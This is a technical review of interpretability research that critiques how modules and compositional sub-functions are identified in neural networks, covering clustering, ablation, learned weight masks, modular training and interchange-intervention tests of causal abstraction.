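The researchers built graphs in which they based the strength of the edge between two units on either the size of the weight connecting them or the squared correlation between their activations on a set of images. They then clustered either the whole network at once or each layer with its neighbours. When a cluster spanned several layers, they split it by layer and tested each piece separately, so they never removed a multi-layer module as a whole.

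To measure importance, they set all the weights into and out of a group to zero and recorded the drop in test accuracy. They measured coherence in three ways:

- Class range is the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy across the classes. It is high if the group matters much more for some classes than for others.
- For the visualisation score, an optimiser generates an image that excites the group as strongly as possible, and the score is the total size of the group's activations. It is high if a single image can excite the whole group.
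- Output entropy measures how undecided the network is about the class of that image.

Each group competed against 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If pᵢ is the rank of group i among these twenty, expressed as a fraction (0.025 for first place and 0.975 for last), the Fisher statistic for a network with n groups is

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Random groups average 0.98, and the maximum is 3.69, which occurs when every cluster ranks first. A second score, the effect measure, compares the sizes of the results instead of their ranks. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a cluster's result and μ is the average result for its random groups. A cluster that does as much damage as its average random group scores 1, and one that does twice as much scores 4/3.

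The table gives the Fisher statistics for whole-network clustering. In each cell, the first number is for clusters based on weights and the second for clusters based on activations.

| Network | Importance | Class range | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.46 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 1.32 / 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 1.73 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 1.10 / 1.09 |
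| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 1.40 | 2.12 / 0.97 | 1.46 / 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.89 | 0.49 / 0.63 | 1.72 / 1.82 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.91 / 1.87 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 1.30 | 1.13 / 0.92 | not tested |

All the importance figures in the table are significantly above chance, as are the visualisation scores for every network except the small convolutional one. For class range, only the weight-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 network beat chance. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks, but not ones specific to a class. This is plausible because many classes share features such as fur or wheels. The researchers were surprised that clustering by weights alone worked about as well as clustering by activations.

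The effect measures are less favourable. Only 5 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method scored clearly above 1 for importance, and four of these used VGG-16. Weight-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 network scored 0.68, despite their significant Fisher statistic. Hod and colleagues explain that the clustering finds some unusually important groups even though the typical group is not important.

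A less interesting possible explanation is that the clusters differ only in how active their units are. Suppose half of a layer's units are active and half are idle, and the damage from removing a group is proportional to the number of active units in it. If the clustering separates active units from idle ones, removing an active cluster does twice the damage of removing a mixed random group, and removing an idle cluster does none. Ranked by damage against random groups, half the clusters come first and half come last, which gives a Fisher statistic of 1.86 and an effect measure of 0.67. These resemble the results for the CIFAR-10 network (1.50 and 0.68). The average damage in this example is the same for clusters as for random groups, so an effect measure below 1 does not necessarily mean that removing clusters does less damage on average.

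The visualisation score has a similar problem when the clusters come from activations. The clustering groups units whose activations rise and fall together, so an image that strongly excites one will tend to excite the rest. Near-copies of a single unit would therefore score very well. Hod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that redundancy explains everything, partly because networks trained without dropout or a weight penalty also did well. However, their tables give identical figures for these networks under different measures, so at least one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

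Their most direct evidence of a division of labour is an illustrative example using the "different" task from the clusterability study, in which a network adds two digits shown side by side. They clustered the first-layer units and mapped how each cluster's activations correlated with the pixels. Almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and more selectively than random groups did, so the clusters separated the left digit from the right. But a first-layer unit responds to the left half because its strong weights come from there, so this finding is close to a description of the wiring. It doesn't show that later units recognise each digit before adding them.

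### Why damage is weak evidence

Removing a group can do a lot of damage even if the group computes nothing. Take the network for (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), in which h1 and h2 are the two AND gates, and add a unit h3 that always equals 1:

y = h1 + h2 + h3 − 1

The answer is still 1 exactly when y is above zero. Removing h1 gives the wrong answer on three of the sixteen input rows, where only x1 AND x2 is true. Removing h3 gives the wrong answer on six, because y is then above zero only when both gates are on. By this test, h3, which is a constant, is twice as important as h1, which is a real sub-function. Comparing h3 with random groups of the same size wouldn't help, since h3 and h1 are both single units. Replacing h3 with its average value instead of zero would show that it carries no information.

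Removing a real sub-function can also do no damage. Suppose the network has two copies of the first gate, each with half the weight:

y = ½h1 + ½h1′ + h2

Deleting either copy leaves every answer correct, so each copy looks useless on its own. Dropout encourages this duplication. Networks may also compensate for damage in less obvious ways.

Comparing clusters with random groups of equal size controls for the number of units removed, but not for how active those units are or how strongly they influence later layers. A better control would match these too. Checking which answers go wrong would also help, because a group that computes x1 AND x2 should matter on the rows where that gate decides the answer. Even this evidence can mislead, since Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience work showing that single-lesion experiments can give a biased picture of what causes what, and that double dissociations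 built from them share the problem.

### Training networks to have separate groups

If ordinary networks have only faint clusters, it may be unfair to expect those clusters to have distinct functions. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, therefore trained networks to have much clearer ones. They divide the units on both sides of a weight matrix W into k groups and define clusterability as

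C = Σ (Wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same group) / Σ Wᵢⱼ²

C is 1 when no weights cross between groups, and about 1/k when the weights are unrelated to the groups. C uses squared weights, so large weights count for more. For example, two weights of 3 inside groups and one weight of 1 between groups give C = 18/19, or 95%, although 86% of the total weight is inside groups. C therefore can't be compared directly with the share of edge weight used for n-cuts.

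They first used spectral clustering to look for groups in networks trained in the ordinary way. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, C was 0.6 with two groups, where chance is 0.5. They call such groups highly enmeshed. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two groups, but with four it scored 0.24, just below the chance value of 0.25. A successful search should beat chance, so either the search failed or the 0.24 is for groups fixed in advance.

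To separate the groups, they trained with the loss

L = L_CE − λC,

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ sets how much clusterability matters. (The paper gives λ as 40 in one place and 20 in another.) They assigned units to groups of equal size before training, simply by position, because starting from better clusters gave no lasting advantage. The loss worked very well as a way to shape the wiring. After two epochs of fine-tuning, Pythia-70m reached 0.98 with two groups and 0.95 with eight. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 with no weights crossing between groups in any of its components.

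The paper's account of whether the modules had different functions changed between versions. The earlier version reported that modules in the CIFAR-10 network specialised in different classes, and that modular language models often needed only one module to get an answer right. The later version, retitled *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

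The revised conclusion depends on comparison with ordinary networks. Any group of units may matter more for some classes than for others, so a difference between classes is evidence for the training method only if it is larger than the differences found for groups in an ordinary network. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, report that the modules did not become reliably more specialised than those in ordinary networks. The later version also reports that, in a test on chemistry questions, the modules of a Gemma language model did not specialise by topic and the modular model performed worse.

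The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret because the paper explains the same chart in two opposite ways. The main text says that usually only one or two of the modular model's four modules could answer a given example alone, compared with three or four in the ordinary model, which would suggest some specialisation. The appendix says that the bars count the modules that failed. On that reading, three of the modular model's four modules could often answer alone, so they would be interchangeable rather than specialised. The paper also reports that the modular GPT-2 got 80% of examples wrong when it had to rely on a single module, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix. The chart can't support either conclusion until someone checks the underlying data.

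In the revised paper, Golechha and colleagues still claim that modular networks have smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, they repeatedly removed connections that the class didn't need and counted the parameters that remained. The circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the modular one. The modular network's missing cross-connections are too few to explain this difference. The paper counts 1,024 of them, although a layer with 64 units on each side, divided into four groups, would have 3,072. Even 3,072 is only about 1% of the network's 271,424 parameters.

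Smaller circuits would make the network easier to study, but they might not match the modules. Two classes could have small circuits that overlap almost completely, or a single circuit could span all four modules.

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that modular layers are simpler, based on the number of patterns in which ReLU units can be on or off. They add the pattern counts of separate groups, but they should multiply them, because the groups can switch independently. Two groups of two units have 4 × 4 = 16 joint patterns, the same as an undivided layer of four units, not 4 + 4 = 8. Cutting connections does restrict what a layer can compute, but this count doesn't show by how much.

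The transformer that adds numbers is perhaps the most informative case, because researchers already know how such networks solve the task. The networks represent numbers as waves and combine them using sines and cosines. Golechha and colleagues found very similar wave patterns in the embeddings of the modular transformer and took this as a sign that it had learned the same algorithm. If they are right, cutting a network into separate groups can leave its algorithm unchanged. Since the groups were also chosen arbitrarily before training, we would then learn little about the steps of the computation from where the cuts were.

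### Ablation gaps in ordinary networks

Rossigneux and Haroun repeated the clusterability training on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and compared it with their own method. Their method also divides a layer into modules, but for each image it turns off all except the module with the strongest total activation. One extra term in the loss encourages one module to be clearly more active than the others on each image, and another encourages equal use of the modules across images. Neither term uses the class labels or penalises connections between modules.

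They measured the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. With four modules, this can range from 0 (no information) to about 1.39. The ordinary network scored 0.036, the one trained for clusterability 0.049, and the one with competing modules 0.649. All three classified 58–59% of images correctly. Competition therefore increased specialisation by class far more than training for clusterability, which had almost no effect. Some of that increase was expected, because the competition terms reward the network for making the choice of module informative about the image.

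The researchers also tested specialisation by ablation. They assigned each class to the module most often strongest for its images, then removed each module in turn and compared the drop in accuracy on the classes assigned to it with the drop on the others. The table gives the results for two layers in percentage points.

| Network | Layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
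| Competing modules | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Trained for clusterability | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Trained for clusterability | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

Rossigneux and Haroun treat these gaps as evidence that their modules matter for the classes assigned to them. But the test would probably produce some gap whatever the modules compute. It assigns each class to the module that is most active for it, so removing that module takes away the largest share of the activity that the class produces. In the second layer, the ordinary network has a gap almost as large as that of the competing modules, though its modules are presumably arbitrary blocks of units. The third layer gives better evidence, since the competing modules have a gap nearly three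 times the ordinary one.

In the network trained for clusterability, one or two modules also owned most of the classes. The effective number of modules, out of four, that owned classes was 2.5 in the second layer and 1.7 in the third. The network's large gap in the second layer therefore doesn't reflect an even division of the classes among the modules.

The competing modules can work alone, which is a stronger sign that they have separate functions. When Rossigneux and Haroun applied competition to both layers, the network classified 59.4% of images correctly with one active module per layer, but only 36.2% with all modules active. When they kept every module active during training, the modules still came to favour different classes but did not work reliably alone.

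Even so, these modules divide up the images rather than the steps of a computation. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, share a module about three times as often as expected by chance. One module may handle dogs and another vehicles, with each doing its whole part of the classification independently.

### How separate the wiring must be

The halves of Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks have to combine their results. In the 2021 version, two of the measures of specialisation have a threshold at Q = 0.49, which corresponds to about 1% of the possible connections between the halves. That is still about 100 connections in each direction, although the halves need to share only one bit. The third measure, based on masks, rose earlier but stayed low until about 89% of the connections between the halves were gone.

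Specialisation in these networks was difficult to measure. A natural test is to freeze a trained half and train a new output layer to name one of the digits, but Béna and Goodman found that this worked very well even when the half's recurrent weights were random and untrained, because its activity still contained so much information about the image. They had to pass the activity through a bottleneck of five units before the test could reveal anything about what the half had learned. Being able to read a result from a group of units is therefore not evidence that the group computed it.

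The 2025 version varied the task and the network to find out when specialisation appears. One factor was how closely the two digits were related. When they were often the same, recognising one revealed much about the other, and the halves didn't specialise. Specialisation was stronger when the halves received letters from two different sets, presumably because learning to read one set helped less with reading the other.

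The other main factor was scarcity. When each half received only its own digit, specialisation depended mostly on the number of connections between the halves. When both halves received both digits, it depended on the number of units, and the halves began to specialise when they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. Networks with plenty of spare capacity have no such pressure, which is a reason for caution when looking for functional modules in them. This result is also an argument for pruning, although here the scarcity was present throughout training.

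Specialisation also depended on how the network gave its answer. When each half had its own output and the network used the more confident one, one half often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with context. The measures counted this as low specialisation because the deciding half needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a division of labour too. It may even be closer to a compositional algorithm than the pattern they were looking for, since one part prepares a result that the other uses. A measure based only on which input each group handles would miss it.

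Specialisation also changed over time within a single run. With many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate. If the images were noisy, it kept falling because each half kept gaining from new information. In another experiment, the digits appeared at different times. Both halves specialised in the first digit while it was the only one visible, and the second half switched to its own digit when that appeared. The wiring stayed the same throughout, so it could not be used to tell which digit a half was working on at a given moment.

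### From function back to wiring

Modules that do different jobs are also not necessarily wired separately. Rossigneux and Haroun's modules came to favour different classes without any penalty on the weights between them.

Groups of units may take on different functions before their wiring separates. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained recurrent networks to reduce the information shared between two predefined groups of units. The groups first took on different functions, and structural separation followed. Someone examining the wiring early in training could therefore have missed a division of labour that already existed, though the wiring would have been a better guide later. Without the pressure to share less information, the networks mixed two memory channels that were independent in the task. Because the experimenters chose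 the two groups in advance and trained them to differ, the result doesn't show that clustering could have found them.

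## Searching for a named sub-function with learned masks

In clustering, the analyst groups units by their connections and then has to find out what each group does. The analyst can instead start with a named sub-function, freeze the trained weights, and learn a mask that selects the weights the network needs to compute it. Csordás and colleagues developed this approach because a unit can carry signals for several functions, while the weights do the computing. In an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores), the input and the stored state can drive the same gate through different weights. A grouping of units has to treat that gate as a whole, but a mask over weights can keep one route and remove the other.

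### Learning a mask

The analyst first chooses a task that isolates the sub-function, usually a subset of the original training examples. For a network trained to add and multiply, this could be the additions alone. Each weight wᵢ then gets a learned number lᵢ, called a logit, and stays in the network with probability σ(lᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability starts at 0.9 for every weight. Each training step works as follows:

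1. For each weight, draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, and compute sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ). This is a sample from the Gumbel-sigmoid distribution, and τ is a temperature, set to 1.
2. Set bᵢ to 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and run the network with the weights wᵢbᵢ.
3. Adjust the logits to reduce the task loss plus a sparsity penalty, α Σ lᵢ.

Rounding sᵢ to 0 or 1 would normally block the gradient, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds when running the network but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. The penalty pushes every logit down equally hard, while the task loss pushes up only the logits of weights that the task needs. At the end of training, the mask keeps every weight with σ(lᵢ) above 0.5.

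The masks are binary because a fractional mask could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. If the strength of the penalty, α, is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights and two sub-functions seem to share more weights than they do, while too high a value removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues chose α by learning a mask for the full task and raising the penalty until performance began to fall, then lowering it slightly. To check that the results were repeatable, they learned two masks for the same pair of image classes, and the weights that both masks kept made up 93% of those that either kept.

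To test whether a subnetwork is specialised, they ran it on a different function, where it should fail. They also inverted the mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps all the other weights. The remaining network should fail on the named function but still perform the other one.

### Different operations and repeated ones

One experiment tested whether networks use different weights for different functions. The networks added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), and an extra input specified which operation to perform. The subnetworks selected by the addition and multiplication masks each scored 100% on their own operation and at most 3% on the other. The feedforward subnetworks tended to ignore the extra input and perform the operation their mask was trained for. The two subnetworks shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the middle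 layers.

Another experiment tested whether a network would learn addition once and reuse the same weights for two sums. Given four numbers, the network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A feedforward network can't send both pairs through the same weights at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other inputs to zero. The table shows what happened in both experiments when they removed the weights that a mask had selected.

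| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that operation | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | First sum, a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Second sum, c + d | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | First sum, a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Second sum, c + d | 2% | 99% |

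The weights for the two sums were much easier to separate than those for addition and multiplication, even though both sums are the same function. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They found a limited bias towards specialisation in the addition and multiplication networks, since removing the weights for multiplication left the feedforward network with only 20% accuracy on addition.

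Learning masks would have revealed reuse if it had been there. When the researchers edited a network so that both pairs of numbers reached its hidden layers in the same form, the masks for the two sums shared nearly all their hidden weights.

A mask finds one set of weights that is enough for a function, but there may be others. In a further check, the researchers removed the selected weights from the hidden layers only and left the input and output layers intact. Accuracy was then around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed, so the hidden layers must have contained other subnetworks that could compute it. The 20% in the table therefore depends partly on cutting the connections that these other subnetworks use.

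Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks rarely reuse weights because routing is hard to learn. To send two pairs of numbers through one adder, a network has to represent both pairs in the same form, but the weights that move the data also transform it.

The same problem appeared when a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in pixel order. A new first layer could have undone each reordering, which would have let the network reuse the later layers. But each task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier tasks until the network began to run out of free weights.

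### New combinations of known commands

A compositional algorithm should apply the same rules to new combinations of familiar parts. Csordás and colleagues looked for such rules in networks trained on SCAN, a set of short commands to be translated into actions ("jump twice" becomes "JUMP JUMP"). They trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command, so both networks could handle all of them. They then learned masks on restricted sets of commands, including one where "jump" appeared only on its own.

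If the network used general rules for "jump" and "twice", the restricted set would still need both rules, so the mask should keep them. Instead, the subnetworks did much worse on the combinations that the restricted set left out. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half the output weights for the jump action. The researchers concluded that the networks used weights specific to particular combinations and had not learned a compositional algorithm.

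A similar pattern appeared in transformers trained on five kinds of school mathematics problem, including differentiation and sorting. Masks learned on easy problems did worse on hard ones, although the same rules applied and the full networks had trained on both.

These results are weaker evidence against compositional algorithms than they seem. They show that the networks could handle the restricted examples without general rules, but not that the networks lacked such rules. The sparsity penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that handles the restricted examples, so if a network contains both a general rule and a shortcut, the mask can keep the shortcut and discard the rule. The spare subnetworks in the addition experiment show that a network can have several ways to do the same thing. Hard problems may also need extra weights for tasks such as reading longer expressions.

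### Two sub-functions in one task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for two sub-functions inside a task that requires both. A network saw four images and had to choose the odd one out. In one version, three of the images showed a shape inside another shape and touching it, while the fourth broke at least one of these conditions. A compositional network would check "inside" and "contact" separately, while another network might compare each image with a learned template of the correct arrangement. Other versions combined one of these conditions with the number of shapes.

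The language tasks used four sentences instead. In one task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, and in the fourth the subject and verb didn't agree. Another task used the agreement between a pronoun such as "himself" and the noun it refers to. The researchers trained two image networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and a small language model, BERT-Small, with three copies of each network per task. Nearly all the copies learned their task almost perfectly.

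They found the subnetworks with continuous sparsification, which multiplies each weight by σ(βs), where s is learned and β grows during training. The method involves no random sampling. A weight with s = 0.05 is multiplied by about 0.5 when β is 1, but by almost 1 when β reaches its final value of 200. After training, the mask keeps the weights with s above zero.

Lepori and colleagues then ran two tests on each subnetwork. In the subnetwork test, the subnetwork for "inside" should do well when the odd image breaks only the "inside" rule and poorly when it breaks only the "contact" rule. In the ablation test, they removed that subnetwork from the full network, and the rest of the network should show the reverse pattern.

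The subnetwork test showed a significant difference in all sixteen combinations of architecture, task and sub-function, but the ablation test did so in only eight. The subnetwork test is easier to pass because the training examples for an "inside" mask already reward the mask for ignoring contact.

The ablation results also varied by task. In ResNet-50 networks trained on number and contact, removing the contact subnetwork damaged contact more than number, but removing the number subnetwork had no clear selective effect. Lepori and colleagues suggest that contact occupies a small module, while number is spread more widely. Contact may instead just be more fragile, so that almost any damage would affect it more. A double dissociation, in which removing each subnetwork mainly harms its own function, would be evidence against this explanation. By the paper's significance tests, only two of the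 eight combinations of architecture and task had one: ResNet-50 on inside and number, and BERT-Small on pronouns. Even these tests used at most three trained networks per task, so they make the results look more certain than they are.

In one of the inside-and-number networks, the masks for the two sub-functions overlapped less than repeated masks for the same sub-function did. But the "inside" masks kept nearly twice as many weights as the "number" masks, and the comparison used only weights that appeared in all three repeats. The overlap score would therefore have been fairly low even if all the "number" weights had also been "inside" weights. Csordás and colleagues avoid this problem with another score, which divides the overlap by the size of the smaller subnetwork.

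Pretraining made the ablation pattern more consistent in BERT-Small but had no clear effect in the image networks. Part of the improvement may come from the size of the subnetworks, since removing fewer weights usually does less damage to other functions. The masks for singular subjects kept about 8,600 of 12.8 million weights in one pretrained model, but at least 320,000 in every model trained from scratch.

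Lepori and colleagues also tested whether pruning a network first changes the search results. They pruned the three ResNet-50 networks trained on number and contact by learning masks for the full task, then searched for the sub-functions again. The results closely resembled those for the dense networks. Patil and colleagues' procedure retrains the network as well as pruning it, so this check only partly covers that procedure.

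### Specialisation without reuse

Most of the two papers' results are about different properties, though the papers seem to disagree about whether networks are compositional. Lepori and colleagues tested whether two different sub-functions use different weights. Their tasks gave the networks little opportunity to learn to reuse weights. The image networks processed all four images with the same weights, but the experimenters built in that sharing.

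Both sets of findings can hold for a network that computes (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4). If it computes the two AND gates in separate hidden units, removing the units for one gate leaves the other intact, so the network is specialised. But it has learned AND twice instead of reusing it. Csordás and colleagues also found specialisation without reuse in their double-addition networks.

The SCAN results are harder to reconcile with the claim that networks often solve tasks compositionally. Lepori and colleagues point out that Csordás and colleagues never searched for a subnetwork that performs a general operation, such as repeating whatever action it receives. Such a search might have found one. Or networks may learn to combine two fixed conditions more readily than they learn rules for an open-ended set of commands.

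### How a mask can create a function

The main objection to all of these experiments is that learning a mask is itself a form of training. It may create a function that the dense network never computed. A network with a single unit is enough to show this:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1)

This unit is positive whenever at least two of its four inputs are on. If a mask removes the connections from x3 and x4 but leaves the other weights unchanged, the unit instead computes x1 AND x2.

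In large networks, masks can do far more than this. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) learned masks for networks with random, untrained weights. The masked networks correctly classified 95.3% of handwritten digits and 65.4% of CIFAR-10 images. When they then replaced each weight with a constant of the same sign and rescaled the weights to compensate for the removed ones, the best results rose to 98.0% and 76.5%. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 97.7% and 78.3%.

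*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* achieved similar results on ImageNet. Its method learns a score for each weight and keeps the weights with the highest scores. In an untrained Wide ResNet-50 whose weights differed only in sign within each layer, it found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of images correctly. This matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights, though a trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%. Masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. The paper attributes this to the number of possible subnetworks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. For example, 100 weights contain about 10²⁹ subnetworks of 50 weights, but only about 10¹³ subnetworks of 10.

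*Partially Frozen Random Networks Contain Compact Strong Lottery Tickets* (2024) notes that such a subnetwork can be stored as a mask and the random seed that generated the weights. The mask must therefore contain everything the network has learned about the task. According to *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024), experiments and recent theory together indicate that masking a random network can be as effective as training its weights.

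Csordás and colleagues give several reasons to think that their masks did not create new functions. Their networks were already trained, and they learned each mask on examples the network could already handle, so the easiest way to do well was to keep the existing computation. They also masked only the early or only the late layers. A new computation in the masked layers would probably not have worked with the original computation in the others, but accuracy usually fell only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, and a smaller version of that network did not have the problem.

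Their experiment on image classes is more open to the objection. They learned masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, and the resulting subnetworks did much worse on that class but only slightly worse on the others. In ResNet-110, the drop was close to 100% for some classes. They took this to mean that each class depends on its own weights. But a mask trained without airplanes does better if the network never answers "airplane", so the mask may have learned to suppress that answer. They prevented the mask from cutting off the airplane output directly, but it could still have removed weights in earlier layers that favoured that answer.

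### Controls with random networks

Lepori and colleagues addressed the objection by repeating their experiments on randomly initialised networks. The masks still produced subnetworks that performed one sub-function better than the other. For ResNet-50, the subnetwork test did not distinguish trained networks from random ones at the 5% level in any of the six cases, so passing it is weak evidence about what the trained network was doing.

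The ablation test gave better evidence. In ResNet-50, the results for trained networks differed significantly from those for random ones in three of the six cases. The exceptions were both sub-functions of the inside-and-contact task, and number in the number-and-contact task. In BERT-Small, all four ablation results differed from those for random models, including the result for the verb sub-function, which had not differed significantly from zero. It differed from the random result because removing the subnetwork from a random BERT-Small often left the model *better* at the target sub-function than at the other one, so zero was the wrong baseline.

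The ablation test has an advantage because the mask is trained to make the subnetwork work, not the remaining weights. If those weights still perform the other sub-function, the ability probably comes from the trained network. However, the researchers used the ablation results to choose their settings. For each network and sub-function, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and layers to mask. Of those whose subnetworks reached 90% accuracy, they kept the one with the largest ablation gap on validation data. They reused the trained networks' settings for the random networks, which therefore did not have the same chance to produce a large gap.

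The random ResNet-50 networks are also a weak control for ablation, because an untrained network can't perform either sub-function even before weights are removed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the trained network would show whether the effect depends on which weights the mask selected. Zhang's experiment on restoring pruned circuits included this kind of control.

A network that passes both tests may not compute the two sub-functions separately. The single unit above passes them perfectly. The mask for x1 AND x2 keeps the first two connections, and the inverted mask keeps the other two, which compute x3 AND x4. Yet the full unit adds all four inputs and responds to x1 and x3 just as it does to x1 and x2. This example is artificial, because the unit was not meant to combine the two gates, but it shows that separate weights can feed a single computation.

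### Later uses of learned masks

Recent studies keep the basic method but search for the mask differently. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses subnetwork probing, which penalises the number of weights that the mask keeps instead of the sum of their logits. It stretches each random mask value to a range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it to between 0 and 1, so a weight can be completely on or off during training. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to models that process sound. DiscoGP learns masks for individual weights and for the connections between larger components at the same time.

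The search method can affect which mask it finds. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) warns that straight-through estimators can bias and slow optimisation. Csordás and colleagues expected this to be a minor problem in their own method, because each gradient passes through the approximation at most once. A more accurate search would still need controls, since it could also be better at building a function out of unrelated weights.

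Whether a mask finds a subnetwork or creates one matters more for some purposes than for others. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses Csordás and colleagues' method to extract subnetworks from trained image classifiers, aiming to make them rely less on misleading correlations in the data. For that purpose, a subnetwork that classifies more reliably is useful even if the mask created it.

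## Causal tests and rival decompositions

If a group of units computes x1 AND x2 and the rest of the network uses the result, removing the group should damage the network's performance. Replacing the group's activations with those from a different input should also change the network's answer exactly as changing x1 AND x2 in the algorithm would. An interchange intervention tests this second prediction. The analyst records the group's activations on one input, the source, then runs the network on another input, the base, and overwrites the group's activations with the recorded ones.

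In the seven-unit network for (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), the first module computes h1 = x1 AND x2, and the second computes h2 = x3 AND x4. On the base input 1,1,0,0, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. On the source input 0,1,0,0, h1 is 0. Inserting this value of h1 into the base run should change the output from 1 to 0, and it does, because h1 and h2 are then both 0.

Ablation would have given the same result here, because the inserted value happens to be zero. Other pairs of inputs show the difference:

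- With base 0,1,0,0 and source 1,1,0,0, the output should rise from 0 to 1. Setting h1 to zero could never do this.
- With base 0,1,0,0 and source 1,0,0,0, the output should stay at 0, because x1 AND x2 is false for both inputs.
- With base 0,1,0,0 and source 0,0,1,1, the output should also stay at 0. The source's own answer is 1, but only because of x3 and x4, which the module should know nothing about.

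There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. For each, the predicted output is (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), with x1 and x2 taken from the source and x3 and x4 from the base. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the share of correct predictions, called interchange intervention accuracy, to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. But the output should change in only 72 of the 256 pairs. For a unit with no influence on the output, the predictions would still be correct in the other 184, giving a score of 72%, so the two kinds of pair are worth scoring separately.

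Interchange interventions also deal with two cases in which ablation was misleading. Removing the constant unit h3 did damage, but giving it its value from another input changes nothing. In the network with two half-weight copies of the first gate, inserting a 1 into either copy raises the output to 1, as predicted, but inserting a 0 into only one copy leaves the output at 1 because the other copy is still active. The predictions all hold only when the analyst overwrites both copies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in language models: when either of two parallel parts is enough, restoring activations in a corrupted run finds both parts, but corrupting an intact run finds neither.

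### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds a general method on this test. The analyst proposes an algorithm, searches for places in the network that might hold its intermediate values, and performs interchange interventions there. In the paper's example, a network that adds three numbers x, y and z might compute x + y first. If some location holds x + y, replacing its activations during a run on 1, 2, 3 with those from a run on 4, 5, 6 should change the output from 6 to (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

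The network's connections don't have to resemble the algorithm's. A fully connected network can have an abstraction with only a few connections, so the method can in principle find a compositional algorithm in a dense network without pruning it.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two language networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A BERT model got 88% of new examples right and partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An LSTM got 46% right and showed no such structure. This suggests that searching for a good location does not by itself produce a match. But the LSTM couldn't do the task, so a network as accurate as BERT but with a different algorithm would have been a better control.

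### Several explanations for one network

An algorithm that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined a network small enough to check nearly exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR). Eighty-five subnetworks computed XOR correctly on their own, and each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. A separate search for units that could hold the intermediate values of two candidate algorithms found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

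The 85 subnetworks are less worrying than the 159 placements, which passed causal tests on the network itself. The subnetworks only had to give the right answers on their own, as with learned masks, so many may do something that the full network does not. Some of the disagreement among the placements may still be harmless. If one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, the value has two valid locations, which the study counts as incompatible explanations. XOR is also an undemanding test, since its four input rows allow only sixteen pairs of base and source inputs.

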